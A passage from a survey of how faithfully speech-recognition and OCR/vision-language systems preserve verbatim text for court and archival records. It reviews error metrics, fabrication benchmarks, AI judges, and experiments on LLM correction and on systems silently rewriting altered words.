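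The team also sorted the alterations into types, such as spelling changes, synonyms and insertions, which is useful because exact match counts a stray space and a missing "not" as the same failure. For the model with the lowest score, most failures were technical faults such as malformed tags and endless repetition, and fewer than 2% of its words were insertions, deletions, synonyms or respellings.

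Exact match is harder to apply to speech because the same spoken words can be written in more than one way. If a caller says "fifty-two," the transcript could use digits or words. A court would need a style guide that settles such choices before it could fairly count a difference as an error.

Lee and colleagues calculate a rewrite rate for their altered pages, which is the share of changed words that a system turns back into their ordinary form. This rate isolates normalization better than the other scores, but it doesn't detect a sentence dropped elsewhere on the page, and nobody can calculate it for a real witness statement.

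### Scores for names, drugs and clinical harm

Some researchers score only the words they consider most important. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of names and specialist terms that the system does not get exactly right. A full name with one wrong letter counts as a complete miss, which is the right standard for identifying a person.

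The case for such scores is strong in medicine. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) found that drug names, diagnoses and similar terms made up 2.7% of the words in a set of mock consultations. A system could get all of them wrong and still have a WER of 2.7%. Behling therefore deletes everything except the terms on a fixed list of 19,373 entries and calculates WER on what remains. Each multi-word name counts as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" earns no credit for the shared word. On accented speech with many drug names, a small version of Whisper had a WER of 23.0% overall and 30.8% on the listed terms.

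Deleting everything that isn't on the list also deletes "not" and "never", so a system could change "no history of asthma" to "history of asthma" without lowering its score. The list also contains no bare numbers, so a tenfold error in a dose would usually go uncounted. In one collection, the list covered only 20.2% of the medical terms that human annotators had marked, partly because it is Canadian and the recordings contained Indian brand names.

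Measures based on recall also miss insertions, because they count only the reference terms that the output lacks. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of Hausa speech, acknowledges that its medical term error rate doesn't penalize inserted terms, so a drug that nobody mentioned could appear in the transcript without affecting the score.

Another approach is to ask clinicians how much each error matters. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with their automatic transcripts. They labelled each difference 0 if it did not change their understanding of the patient's condition, 1 if it did but with minimal clinical impact, and 2 if the impact was significant. They agreed on 79% of cases before discussing the rest.

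WER correlated weakly with these labels, with a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores that compare meaning did better, but the best reached only 0.42. In one case, a patient answering a question about breathing said "not throat", and the transcript had "not so". The clinicians rated this error as significant, but WER was about 12%, and the two texts scored 0.97 out of 1 on a widely used similarity measure.

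The clinical scale ranks errors by danger well, but its lowest category is far too lenient for a verbatim record. In one example from the clinicians' instructions, a patient says the eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty", and the transcript adds "that's all", which the patient never said. The instructions call for a score of 0. The added words make no difference to a doctor, but they would matter a good deal to a lawyer asking whether the patient had anything else to report.

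### Fabrication benchmarks

Fabrication is easiest to measure on audio without speech, where any text is an error. *AURA* (2026) reports the rate of these errors before and after applying Whisper's normalization rules, which remove some of the evidence. For recordings of speech, it uses word error rate (WER) but acknowledges that this doesn't identify fabricated passages.

For *HALAS*, annotators listened to 3,611 short clips from the earnings calls and marked words in seven systems' transcripts that had no phonetic match in the audio. They found fabrications in transcripts with WERs as low as 6.25%, so a low WER doesn't rule them out. Between 21% and 44% of outputs contained fabrications, a much higher share than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed.

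Many of the invented words were short, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes". A stray "yes" is probably harmless in an earnings call, but after a lawyer's question it would be read as the answer.

Benchmarks of this kind miss most normalization. If a model changes "Thomsen" to "Thompson", an annotator following these instructions would not mark it, because the similar sound makes it a phonetic match. Missing words don't count either, because an annotator can only mark text that is there.

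### AI models as judges

Human listeners are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly give a language model the reference and the output and ask it to classify the errors. Whether this works for a strict record depends largely on the model's instructions.

Li and Ray's judge classifies an error as significant if it changes the sense or misspells something like a name or an account number. It agreed well with human raters but missed about 24% of the errors they considered significant. Smaller models used as judges missed around 40%. The judges in Barański and colleagues' test did worse. Even when given the correct text, two models from 2024 and 2025 found 63% and 36% of the outputs that contained fabrications, and at least half of the outputs they flagged contained none.

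In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate fabrication rates for 20 speech systems and found that a system can have a low word error rate (WER) and still fabricate text. They compared the model's judgments with people's on 500 samples, all from outputs with a WER above 60%. This comparison shows how well the model recognizes badly garbled transcripts, but not whether it would detect one changed word in an otherwise perfect page.

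Ellis and colleagues tuned an automated judge to imitate their clinicians. It gave the agreed label in 45 of 50 test cases, a score between those of the two clinicians. The judge was instructed to treat fillers and minor rephrasing as having no clinical impact. One example of harmless rephrasing in its instructions is "probably about six months ago" transcribed as "that's six months okay". This transcript omits "probably about", the patient's own statement of doubt, which could be important in a cross-examination.

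Some scoring schemes go further and reward tidying. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Transcription to Reformulation*, propose that speech systems should aim for any text the recording supports, at one of four levels from literal transcription to structured summaries. Their second level allows changes to punctuation and format but not to names, numbers or negations, which would be a sensible minimum standard for an edited record. The third allows systems to remove hesitations and standardize dialect.

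Wang and colleagues measure comprehensibility as a weighted average of faithfulness, coverage, preservation of key information, conciseness and readability. With equal weights, a gain of a tenth of a point in readability could offset an equal loss in faithfulness. They separately assess whether the recording supports the text, but a court that saw only the average could choose the system whose edits read most smoothly.

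### Choosing a measure for a strict record

The table applies each measure to four edits from the earlier invented examples. The entries follow from the definitions above, and those for AI judges assume the judges are told to assess meaning.

| Measure | "Um" dropped | "Not" dropped | "Thomsen" becomes "Thompson" | Sentence invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
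| WER on raw text | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| WER after Whisper's rules | Not counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Rewrite rate | Not counted | Not counted | Counted if planted | Not counted |
| Recall of names and drugs | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Clinical severity | Not counted | Counted if clinical | Not counted | Counted if clinical |
| Fabrication label | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
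| AI judge of meaning | Not counted | Usually counted | Usually counted | Usually counted |

Where any edit is a defect, the first two rows are the only safe starting point. For copied text, exact match is enough. For speech, a court needs a strict verbatim reference, a WER calculated with as little normalization as its style guide allows, and a list of the differences for someone to read. Severity scores can help that person decide which differences to read first. If the system includes a correction step, the buyer should also ask for its break-rate.

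Reading every difference takes time. Li and Ray found that flagging any remaining difference caught at least 95% of the errors that people considered significant, but 54% to 81% of the flags marked changes those people thought unimportant. Those people were judging calls to a bank, and a court would presumably want to keep some of the details they dismissed.

All of this requires a reference transcript that someone has checked against the recording. A court that had one for every hearing would not need the software, and in practice it can check only a sample. The sample lets the court estimate how often a system alters what people say, but finding the altered lines in any other transcript still requires checking it against the audio.

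## Experiments on speech transcription

Researchers usually test speech systems on recordings that people have already transcribed by hand, so they can check every line. The best-known of these experiments, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used 13,140 recordings of about one sentence each from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group who don't. The team ran every recording through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

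### Invented sentences in 2023

The second run helped the team find fabrications, because invented text tends to change between runs while correctly transcribed words mostly stay the same. A program selected recordings whose two transcripts differed by more than one word and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers reviewed these by hand. In one recording, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". One of Whisper's transcripts added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the other added an instruction to dip some sticks in egg wash.

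The paper reports that 187 recordings, or 1.4%, produced a fabrication in at least one run. Those recordings had two transcripts each, and 312 of the 374 transcripts contained invented text, so 125 recordings produced a fabrication both times and 62 only once. The rate for a single run was about 1.2%. At that rate, an hour of testimony cut into ten-second pieces would have contained about four invented passages.

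Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 fabrications harmful. About half of the harmful ones involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. Others contained invented names, family relationships or illnesses, or sounded like a video presenter. In one transcript, a speaker hesitantly describes a boy taking an umbrella, and the fabricated text adds a "terror knife" and several killings.

The count is probably too low, because the method missed any fabrication that was the same in both runs. Whisper's stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching", seem especially likely to recur unchanged.

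Fabrications appeared in transcripts of 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of those of the control group. The recordings of people with aphasia also contained more time without speech, 41% on average compared with 15%. When the researchers included both factors in one statistical model, more time without speech still predicted fabrications, but the effect of aphasia was only marginally significant. A frightened witness who pauses often might therefore face some of the same risk.

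The team then ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable fabrications. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not reveal recordings on which only a rival fails. By December 2023, after an update, Whisper produced fabrications on only 12 of the 187.

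Later evidence shows that recognizers other than Whisper fabricate text. In Barański and colleagues' collection of difficult clips from earnings calls, three NVIDIA recognizers did so in 30% to 34% of clips, which is within the range for the four versions of Whisper. All seven systems invented thirteen of the same words and phrases.

### Silence, music and noise

If pauses cause fabrications, adding pauses should produce more fabrications. In 2025, Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before, after or on both sides of 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The share of transcripts containing a repeating loop or one of Whisper's stock phrases rose from 0.3% with one second of added sound to 44.5% with 30 seconds. In a similar test, using a good voice detector to remove the stretches without speech before transcription reduced the overall rate from 21.3% to 0.2%.

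Other researchers have used audio with no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested several versions of Whisper on 1,810 such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, includes results for three newer recognizers.

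| System | Audio | Clips that produced text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Near-silence | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | Music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | Other sounds without a voice | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | City noise | 89.2% | *AURA* |
| Whisper large-v3 | Mixed sounds without speech | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
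| Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| FunASR | Noise | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

Most of the Whisper figures are about twice the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found in their large test of the same version. Their test used the default settings for Whisper's built-in silence checks, which may explain part of the gap. According to Zolkepli, some of the software that companies use to run Whisper omits these checks. The figures also depend on which outputs are counted. Zolkepli counted only those that contained words, but large-v3 produced some output, even if only a full stop, for all 1,810 clips.

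The newer recognizers still produced text for at least a quarter of the noise clips, but they rarely fabricate text when transcribing ordinary speech. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports fabrication rates between 0.014% and 0.345% for a version of Qwen3-ASR on five groups of standard speech tests. Standard tests probably understate the problem, because their makers usually cut recordings to the parts where someone is talking. Zolkepli found signs of fabrication in 0.41% of clips from a collection of online audio cut to speech, and in 54.7% of clips from an uncut collection. Courtroom recordings that run through pauses and adjournments are closer to the uncut collection.

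General-purpose models that accept audio can also invent speech. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which researchers played several models a clip of noise and asked what the speaker says. GPT-4o's audio version produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." A smaller model, Step-Audio-2-Mini, correctly identified the clip as white noise. The question implied that someone was speaking, which may have encouraged the inventions, but a request to transcribe a recording implies the same.

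Developers can train a speech recognizer to output nothing when no one is speaking, but it may then leave out real speech. One version of Whisper, retrained mainly for Malay with extra clips of noise, produced words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's voice-free sounds. However, it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original, and produced nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. Such a transcript might omit a person's "no, no, no" to a police officer. The change of language may account for some of the lost speech.

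*AURA* shows the same trade-off within one method. After 25 rounds of training, an existing technique had reduced the share of city-noise clips for which the model produced text to about 1%, but had raised the word error rate (WER) on clear read speech from 1.9% to 15.2%. Lighter retraining of a small part of the network reduced the share of noise clips with text to 2.1% and raised the WER only to 2.1%.

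Zolkepli trained Whisper on both noise with an empty transcript and synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model had examples in which "thank you for watching" was the correct transcript. The best version produced words for 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of a set of real voice-free recordings, though the original model did so for nearly all of them.

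### Gaps, cut-off sentences and short answers

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on real speech altered in controlled ways. One test inserted three or five bursts of noise, each under half a second long, between stretches of speech. The average word error rate for English conversation rose from 19.9% to 87.6%, but for sentences read aloud it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%. Human listeners made errors in 4.7% of the words in samples from the benchmark, so most of the speech remained intelligible.

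Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest general-purpose model in the test, had an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech in four languages but 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. This gap is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from a vendor's headline figure, though models released since the test may perform differently.

The team also cut English recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word, to see whether systems would complete them. Between 6.1% and 12.4% of the transcripts contained fabricated meaning, depending on the system. For complete utterances of fewer than six words, the range was 20.5% to 38.5%. These figures are rough because an AI judge produced them, using the method of Atwany and colleagues. But witnesses often give very short answers, and a system given only "I can't" has no surrounding sentence to use as context. Tay and colleagues warn of transcripts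 in which "no I can" becomes "no I can't".

### Accent, dialect and hesitation

An accent does not always lead to many errors. In the same benchmark, the seven systems had word error rates of 2.2% to 6.8% on clips of English speakers with non-native accents, which averaged three and a half seconds. On children's English, the rates were 18.2% to 29.4%, which would matter in an interview with a child witness.

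Longer, unscripted speech is harder to transcribe. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested CrisperWhisper, the version of Whisper that Wagner and colleagues built to keep hesitations, on five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Although the microphones were good and each extract contained only one voice, about 10% of the transcripts' content was wrong, mostly because the system had substituted one word or phrase for another.

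Most of the substitutions sounded like the speaker's words, and most changed the meaning. For example, "music or radio" became "music already", and "summer's" became "some of us". The system also standardized grammar by changing "they was" to "they were". Harrington and colleagues count that change as preserving the meaning, which is fair for their purpose. But "they was" belongs to the speaker's dialect, and changing it in a strict verbatim record is an unrequested normalization.

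The three researchers could not make out 69 stretches of the speech. CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. The researchers excluded these stretches from the error count. They made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, so if seeing a wrong word sometimes led them to hear it, the true error rate is higher than 10%.

The average also hides large differences between speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) reports WERs for the same recordings ranging from 3.1% for one man to 32.4% for another, referred to as Matthew. Matthew spoke fast and indistinctly, and often repeated words or broke them off. The researchers attribute many of the transcription errors for a third man, Jake, to his Yorkshire accent, in which "the"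 can shrink to almost nothing.

Wormald and Harrington also checked which kinds of hesitation were transcribed. CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93% of "uh"s and "um"s, 73% to 78% of repeated or abandoned phrases, and 30% to 56% of repeated or broken-off words. Verbatim training had apparently solved the problem of fillers but not of broken-off words. A lawyer may well care more about the broken-off words, since a witness who starts to say a name and stops has revealed more than one who says "um".

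Harrington's evidence to a House of Lords committee, *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, gives an example of a mistranscribed half-word. A speaker said, "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The transcript reads, "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." Every word in the transcript is ordinary English, but the system completed the broken word, made the false start a separate sentence and changed a habit into something happening at the moment.

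Some speech recognizers keep disfluencies. *Mind the Pause* (2026) examined transcripts of conversations in Bengali, Hindi and Marathi and found that fillers, repetitions, broken syllables and abandoned clauses often remained. The tendency to remove them therefore varies between systems and languages, as one would expect if it comes partly from the training transcripts. Some commercial services offer settings for keeping disfluencies, but these don't work perfectly, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

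Speech systems may also cut off people who stutter before they finish, and the transcript doesn't show that words are missing. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Findlater and others in which speech products had a word error rate of 19.8% and a truncation rate of 23.8% for people who stutter.

### Police interviews and court hearings

In England and Wales, courts often rely on the transcript of a suspect's police interview without hearing the recording. *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (Harrington, 2023) tested whether speech recognition could produce a first draft for police staff to correct. Harrington used research recordings chosen to resemble forensic material, not real interviews. The speakers had either a standard southern English or a West Yorkshire accent. She ran a clear and a degraded version of each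 recording through services from Amazon, Google and Rev.

Accent had no statistically significant effect on the WER, but it affected the kinds of errors. Most errors were omissions for the southern speakers and substitutions for the Yorkshire speakers. Harrington considers substitutions potentially more damaging. In her evidence to the Lords, she cites a transcript in which a Yorkshire speaker's "muddy" became "moody". Another example, "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff", is more obviously wrong; the original remark was about staff.

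Harrington's 2023 study concluded that Amazon's drafts might be usable, because they contained few errors and most were easy to identify. Her later work gives less reason to rely on people to correct the drafts. In an experiment she describes to the Lords, participants checked an automatic transcript against the audio. The speaker had said "But yeah, no", and the transcript read "Yeah I know". Only 40% of participants corrected it, although the error turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Harrington attributes such misses to priming, in which people tend to hear the words they have just read.

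Existing police transcripts set a low standard for software to meet. According to research Harrington reviews, police transcribers receive little or no training, summarize long stretches and paraphrase others. Legal transcribers have also corrected the grammar of lawyers, expert witnesses and police interviewers while leaving that of suspects and lay witnesses as spoken. Software wouldn't treat speakers differently based on their role, so it could be fairer in this respect, even if it is less fair to people with regional accents.

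Harrington describes a 2022 test in which she and two colleagues ran a poor phone recording of five people in a busy restaurant through twelve commercial transcription services. Even on relatively clear utterances by one person, the best service matched only 70% of the words on average. One transcript turned a possibility into a fact by changing "that would have to be huge" to "that was absolutely huge".

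Courts use words that are rare elsewhere, and general-purpose systems replace them with common ones. Some systems transcribe "my lady", which barristers pronounce "mee-lady", as "melody", and can turn "inherent vice", a term from insurance law, into "in your advice". Researchers at the University of Surrey tried to fix this by training a recognizer on 139 hours of UK Supreme Court hearings and on legal documents. According to the university's press release, *Justice is being lost in translation* (Gould, 2025), the recognizer made up to 9% fewer errors than leading commercial tools and was better at capturing case names, legal provisions and judges' titles.

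The Surrey system makes words that are common in court more probable, just as a better-matched prior would for words common in the neurology ward in the earlier example. The gain is modest, and "up to" suggests that it was smaller against some of the tools. Supreme Court hearings consist mainly of legal argument by experienced advocates, so a system tuned to their speech might do no better, or even worse, with a nervous witness in a criminal trial.

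### Where correction by a language model helped

Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that a corrector without access to the audio damaged many correct drafts, but two other studies report large improvements for languages that speech recognizers handle relatively badly.

In *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)*, Timmel, Vogel and colleagues (2025) used Whisper to transcribe 801 hours of debates in the cantonal parliament of Bern. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correct each segment using the matching passage of the parliament's official minutes. On 50 minutes of manually transcribed speech, the word error rate (WER) fell from 15.7% to 11.1%. The number of correct names, places, parties and legal references rose from 52 of 72 to all 72. For example, the model restored the surname "Alberucci", which Whisper had transcribed as "Alba Rutschi".

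We can't credit GPT-4o with all of the improvement in WER, because the final version also used settings that made Whisper search more thoroughly for the best transcript. The gain in names is easier to explain, because the minutes contained the right spellings and the system retrieved the right passage for 94.1% of the segments checked. The model could therefore base its changes on the minutes instead of guessing from general knowledge.

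The model could have copied the minutes' polished wording instead of restoring the speaker's, and the researchers told it to stay close to the transcript. In their one published example, Whisper had written, in effect, "when he is sitting next to the car", and the minutes had "when you arrive at the car". GPT-4o produced "when you are next to the car", which is what the speaker had said. When Timmel and colleagues tried a newer model, GPT-4.1, it repeatedly changed verb forms and sometimes introduced errors, although the WER still fell overall.

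The debates were in Swiss German and the transcripts are in Standard German, so even a perfect transcript changes most of the members' wording. The experiment is good evidence that correction can recover content and names, but it can't show whether correction would preserve hesitations or dialect.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) studied West Frisian, a language of about 400,000 speakers in the Netherlands. A corrector might score well on published sentences only because it saw them in training, so the team recorded four men reading 203 sentences that were not available online, some from a storybook and some written for the study by a native speaker. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then corrected the speech recognizer's output.

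The word error rate (WER) fell from 21.1% to 13.8%. Correction improved 54.9% of the recorded sentences, degraded 7.5% and left the rest with the same score. The model received the recognizer's five most likely transcripts of each sentence instead of one, which preserves some information about the sound. In an example from a public collection, the candidate transcripts had "mat", "moat" and "hat" in one position, and GPT-5.1 replaced them with the correct word, "mar" ("only").

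GPT-5.1 removed 1,129 errors from the transcripts of the new recordings and introduced 222. Based on the error rates, the test contained about 12,450 words, so in a 10,000-word transcript of similar quality the model would remove about 900 errors and add about 180. That would be an excellent result for subtitles, but a court transcript would contain about 180 new errors that read as fluent Frisian.

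The quality of the draft largely determines whether such a trade is worthwhile. GPT-5.1 removed 43% of the errors it received and added 1.8 errors per 100 words. If both rates stayed the same for other drafts, correction would break even when

0.43 × WER = 1.8%

which gives a WER of about 4%. Below that level, the model would add more errors than it removed. The rates would surely change somewhat with a better draft, so this is only a rough guide. But the best English recognizers now average about 4.4% on a popular public leaderboard, according to Harrington and colleagues, so a court with a good system and a clear recording may already be near the point where correction stops helping.

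Limiting the model's freedom more strictly reduces the damage, but also the improvements. On the public collection of Frisian speech, Hao and colleagues also made GPT-5.1 choose one of the five candidates without rewriting anything. It degraded only about 3% of the sentences, but improved 13.6% of them, compared with 35.1% when it could rewrite freely.

The correctors in both studies also had more to work from than a text-only corrector that sees a single draft. Those in Bern had official minutes, and those in the Frisian test had five candidate transcripts.

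The Frisian speakers were also reading well-formed sentences aloud, so the most probable wording was usually the right one. The team instructed the model to correct any grammatical errors it found. That did little harm when the sentences contained none, but a model following the same instructions would change "they was" in a transcript of a witness's testimony.

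## Experiments on reading page images and copying text

Lee and colleagues tested whether software copies a page or rewrites it. They took 1,455 passages from websites in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and turned every passage into a legible one-page document. They gave the pages to 15 systems: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five vision-language models built for reading documents, and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. They prompted the general-purpose models for all the text on the page and did not mention spelling mistakes.

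### Altered words on legible pages

The team altered words in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Random substitution replaces every letter, producing something like "xkpmewqi". Lookalike substitution swaps letters for similarly shaped ones, as in "stsndord". An unaltered copy of each page shows how well a system reads ordinary text.

Thirteen of the 15 systems had a word error rate (WER) below 1.5% on the unaltered English pages. Scrambling about 7% of the words raised the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points for Tesseract, docTR and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, but by 1.0 to 6.9 points for the other seven general-purpose models. The team also checked how often a misread word came out in its ordinary spelling. The table gives the English results for eight systems.

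| System | Kind | Scrambled words misread | Misreadings that restored the ordinary word | Unaltered words misread on the same pages | Words misread on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.69% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.40% |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.80% | 0% | 0.68% | 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose | 0.60% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General-purpose | 3.37% | 24% | 2.45% | 0.73% |
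| Qwen3.5-4B | General-purpose | 3.00% | 27% | 2.18% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose | 3.95% | 31% | 2.93% | 0.40% |
| olmOCR-2 | Document reading | 4.81% | 59% | 3.76% | 0.42% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General-purpose | 10.40% | 46% | 7.89% | 1.34% |

Figures such as 27% and 59% must be shares of the words that a system got wrong, not of all the scrambled words, as Lee and colleagues describe them. Their categories contain only errors, yet add up to 100% for every system, including Tesseract, which misread hardly any scrambled words. On that reading, olmOCR-2 restored about 3% of all scrambled words (59% of the 4.81% it got wrong) and Qwen3.5-4B restored fewer than 1%. A typical page had 44 scrambled words, so olmOCR-2 would silently correct about one per page and Qwen3.5-4B about one every three pages.

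Neither traditional program restored a single word, as expected of software that works character by character. Gemini-3-Flash's result is more surprising, because a general-purpose language model must have strong expectations about English spelling. Its reading of the letters was presumably good enough to outweigh them, so strong expectations about language don't make rewriting inevitable.

Most of the extra errors were in unaltered words. On a clean page of 600 words, Qwen3-VL-4B misread two or three. When the page contained scrambled words, the model misread about 16 of the unaltered ones, a rate 7.3 times as high. For olmOCR-2, the rate rose ninefold. A document with a few odd spellings may therefore come out worse throughout, and a clerk who checks only the odd words would miss most of the errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that these errors share a mechanism with rewriting, because systems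 that made more of them also tended to rewrite more. However, they sorted only the errors on altered words by type, so the errors elsewhere could include skipped or garbled lines, which would be a different fault.

A second experiment raises doubts about how the errors divide between altered and unaltered words. The team highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. It misread 31% of the scrambled words and restored 4.9%, compared with 4% and about 1.2% when it transcribed whole pages. Asking for a single word may make the model more likely to answer with a real one. But the scoring program may also have matched some errors on the full pages to the wrong words. If so, the table understates how often systems misread altered words and overstates how often they misread unaltered ones.

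### Word length and the model's internal activity

In the highlighted-word experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 20 of about 400 scrambled words. Eighteen of these had four to six letters and two had seven. It restored none of the 138 words with eight or more letters. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff at eight letters, but with so few restored words, its exact position is uncertain. Longer words are probably harder to restore because shuffling them leaves less of their usual shape.

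To find out where rewriting begins, the team compared how the model processed the original and altered versions of each page. The model passes its input through 36 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. At every fourth layer and at the last one, the team scored how closely the lists for the two versions matched, with 1 meaning that the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The score stayed above 0.999 up to the thirteenth layer, then fell. By the last layer it averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random letters.

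Nineteen of the 20 restored words came from the quarter of cases in which the alteration had changed the model's last layer least. The model never restored a random string, which resembles no particular word. It also gave the altered word more attention than the original at several layers, about twice as much at two of them, so a lack of attention to the strange spelling does not explain the restorations. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites an altered word when the word's internal representation stays close to that of the ordinary word.

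That may explain less than it appears to, because the last layer's activity largely determines the next word. If the model is about to write "problem" in both cases, its last layer should look similar in both, whatever the reason. A better test of cause would be to change the activity at an earlier layer and check whether the output changes. The team also probed only one model.

In about 4% of cases the model answered with a different word from the same page, such as "innovation" for "Leonardo" in an article about innovation. Lee and colleagues attribute these answers to alterations that made the word unreadable. But the model also gave wrong answers for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so it may often have failed to find the highlighted word.

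### What artificial typos can show

The lookalike words are weaker evidence of rewriting than the scrambled ones, because some swaps, such as "rn" for "m", are almost invisible in small print. A system that returns the ordinary word in such a case may have misread the altered one.

A typist is more likely to swap two letters or omit one than to scramble a whole word. These errors stay closer to the correct spelling, so models may correct real typos more often than they corrected the scrambled words in this test. Real scans are also blurred or stained, which gives expected wording more influence on the output. But few official pages contain 44 misspellings, and the damage to unaltered words might be smaller on a page with only one or two. The team altered only words of four or more letters and left numbers alone, so the test provides no evidence about how models handle "not", dates or sums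 of money.

Most of the models had seven billion parameters or fewer, and the commercial ones were the lighter versions in their families. Making a model larger doesn't seem to remove the problem by itself. Scrambling raised the error rate by about 1.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and by 1.4 for the 27-billion version. Telling two of the models not to correct anything reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

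The results in other languages are less consistent than the English ones. Lee and colleagues report that traditional OCR was again the most robust, followed by the document-reading models. But altered characters did not raise Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on Chinese pages, and Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, misread 40% of the words on unaltered Korean pages. A program that reads a script this poorly is of little use to an archive, even if it rarely rewrites text.

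The team also tested how well systems could extract ten-character product codes, such as "B0CNSR37BD", from 150 real product-compliance documents. These codes have no meaning, much like the reference numbers on court exhibits. Vision-language models that read the pages directly had a median score of 69% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. The median was 93% when a separate program first transcribed the page and a language model then picked out the codes. This fits the idea that separating reading from interpretation protects unusual strings. But the language model there was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably much larger than the models that worked alone and may have been better at finding the codes.

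### Typed and printed documents

Tests on real archival documents show how systems handle mistakes people actually make. Gardella and colleagues tested 18 configurations of open systems on 175 pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship's archive. The pages are mostly typewritten, and the microfilm scans are pure black and white with heavy noise. The researchers prompted the general-purpose models to preserve spelling, abbreviations and punctuation.

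The vision-language models corrected some mistakes and left others. The best-performing model, Qwen 3.6, changed "avejas" to "abejas" ("bees") but left "permamentes" misspelled. A historian therefore can't tell from the transcript whether a correctly spelled word was correct on the page.

Besides changing spelling, some models added names to clearly printed lists of people and replaced one country or person with another. In an archive used to identify victims, an added name could be far more serious than a page of garbled letters. On a patch with no readable text, most of the models wrote plausible words instead of the requested marker for illegible text. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from learned patterns rather than from the page.

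docTR did not appear to correct spelling, but it misread far more. Its median WER was 25%, compared with 5% for Qwen 3.6. On these pages, an archive that chose docTR to avoid silent corrections would have to repair about five times as many errors, although many of them would be easier to notice. Gardella and colleagues chose examples of each fault instead of counting how often it occurred, so nobody can calculate from their results how many of Qwen's errors were corrections.

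Surya, another of the vision-language models, corrected Spanish spelling less than the others did, but it often output an English word when the word on the page was hard to read. The researchers suggest that its training had biased it more strongly toward English than toward Spanish.

A model can also make an old document look older than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested models on 1,029 pages of Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The models frequently inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reforms had removed from this kind of type decades before the books were printed, although Levchenko had expected them to modernize the spelling. GPT-4o inserted such letters in 59% of the files.

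The basic prompt asked models to "preserve the original Old Russian orthography", which may have encouraged the extra letters. Either way, the finding shows that normalization can make a text more archaic as well as more modern. A model moves the text toward what it predicts for such a document, which for an eighteenth-century Russian book may be more archaic than what is on the page. A proofreader looking only for modern spellings would miss these changes.

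Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well the models handled the old letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, had a character error rate (CER) of 3.4% across all text but 9.8% on the letters particular to the period. For Gemini 2.0, the figures were 6.1% and 32.0%. A historian of spelling would presumably most want to keep those letters. Both Gemini models are older ones. Tesseract did far worse, with a CER of 21.6% on a sample of the pages.

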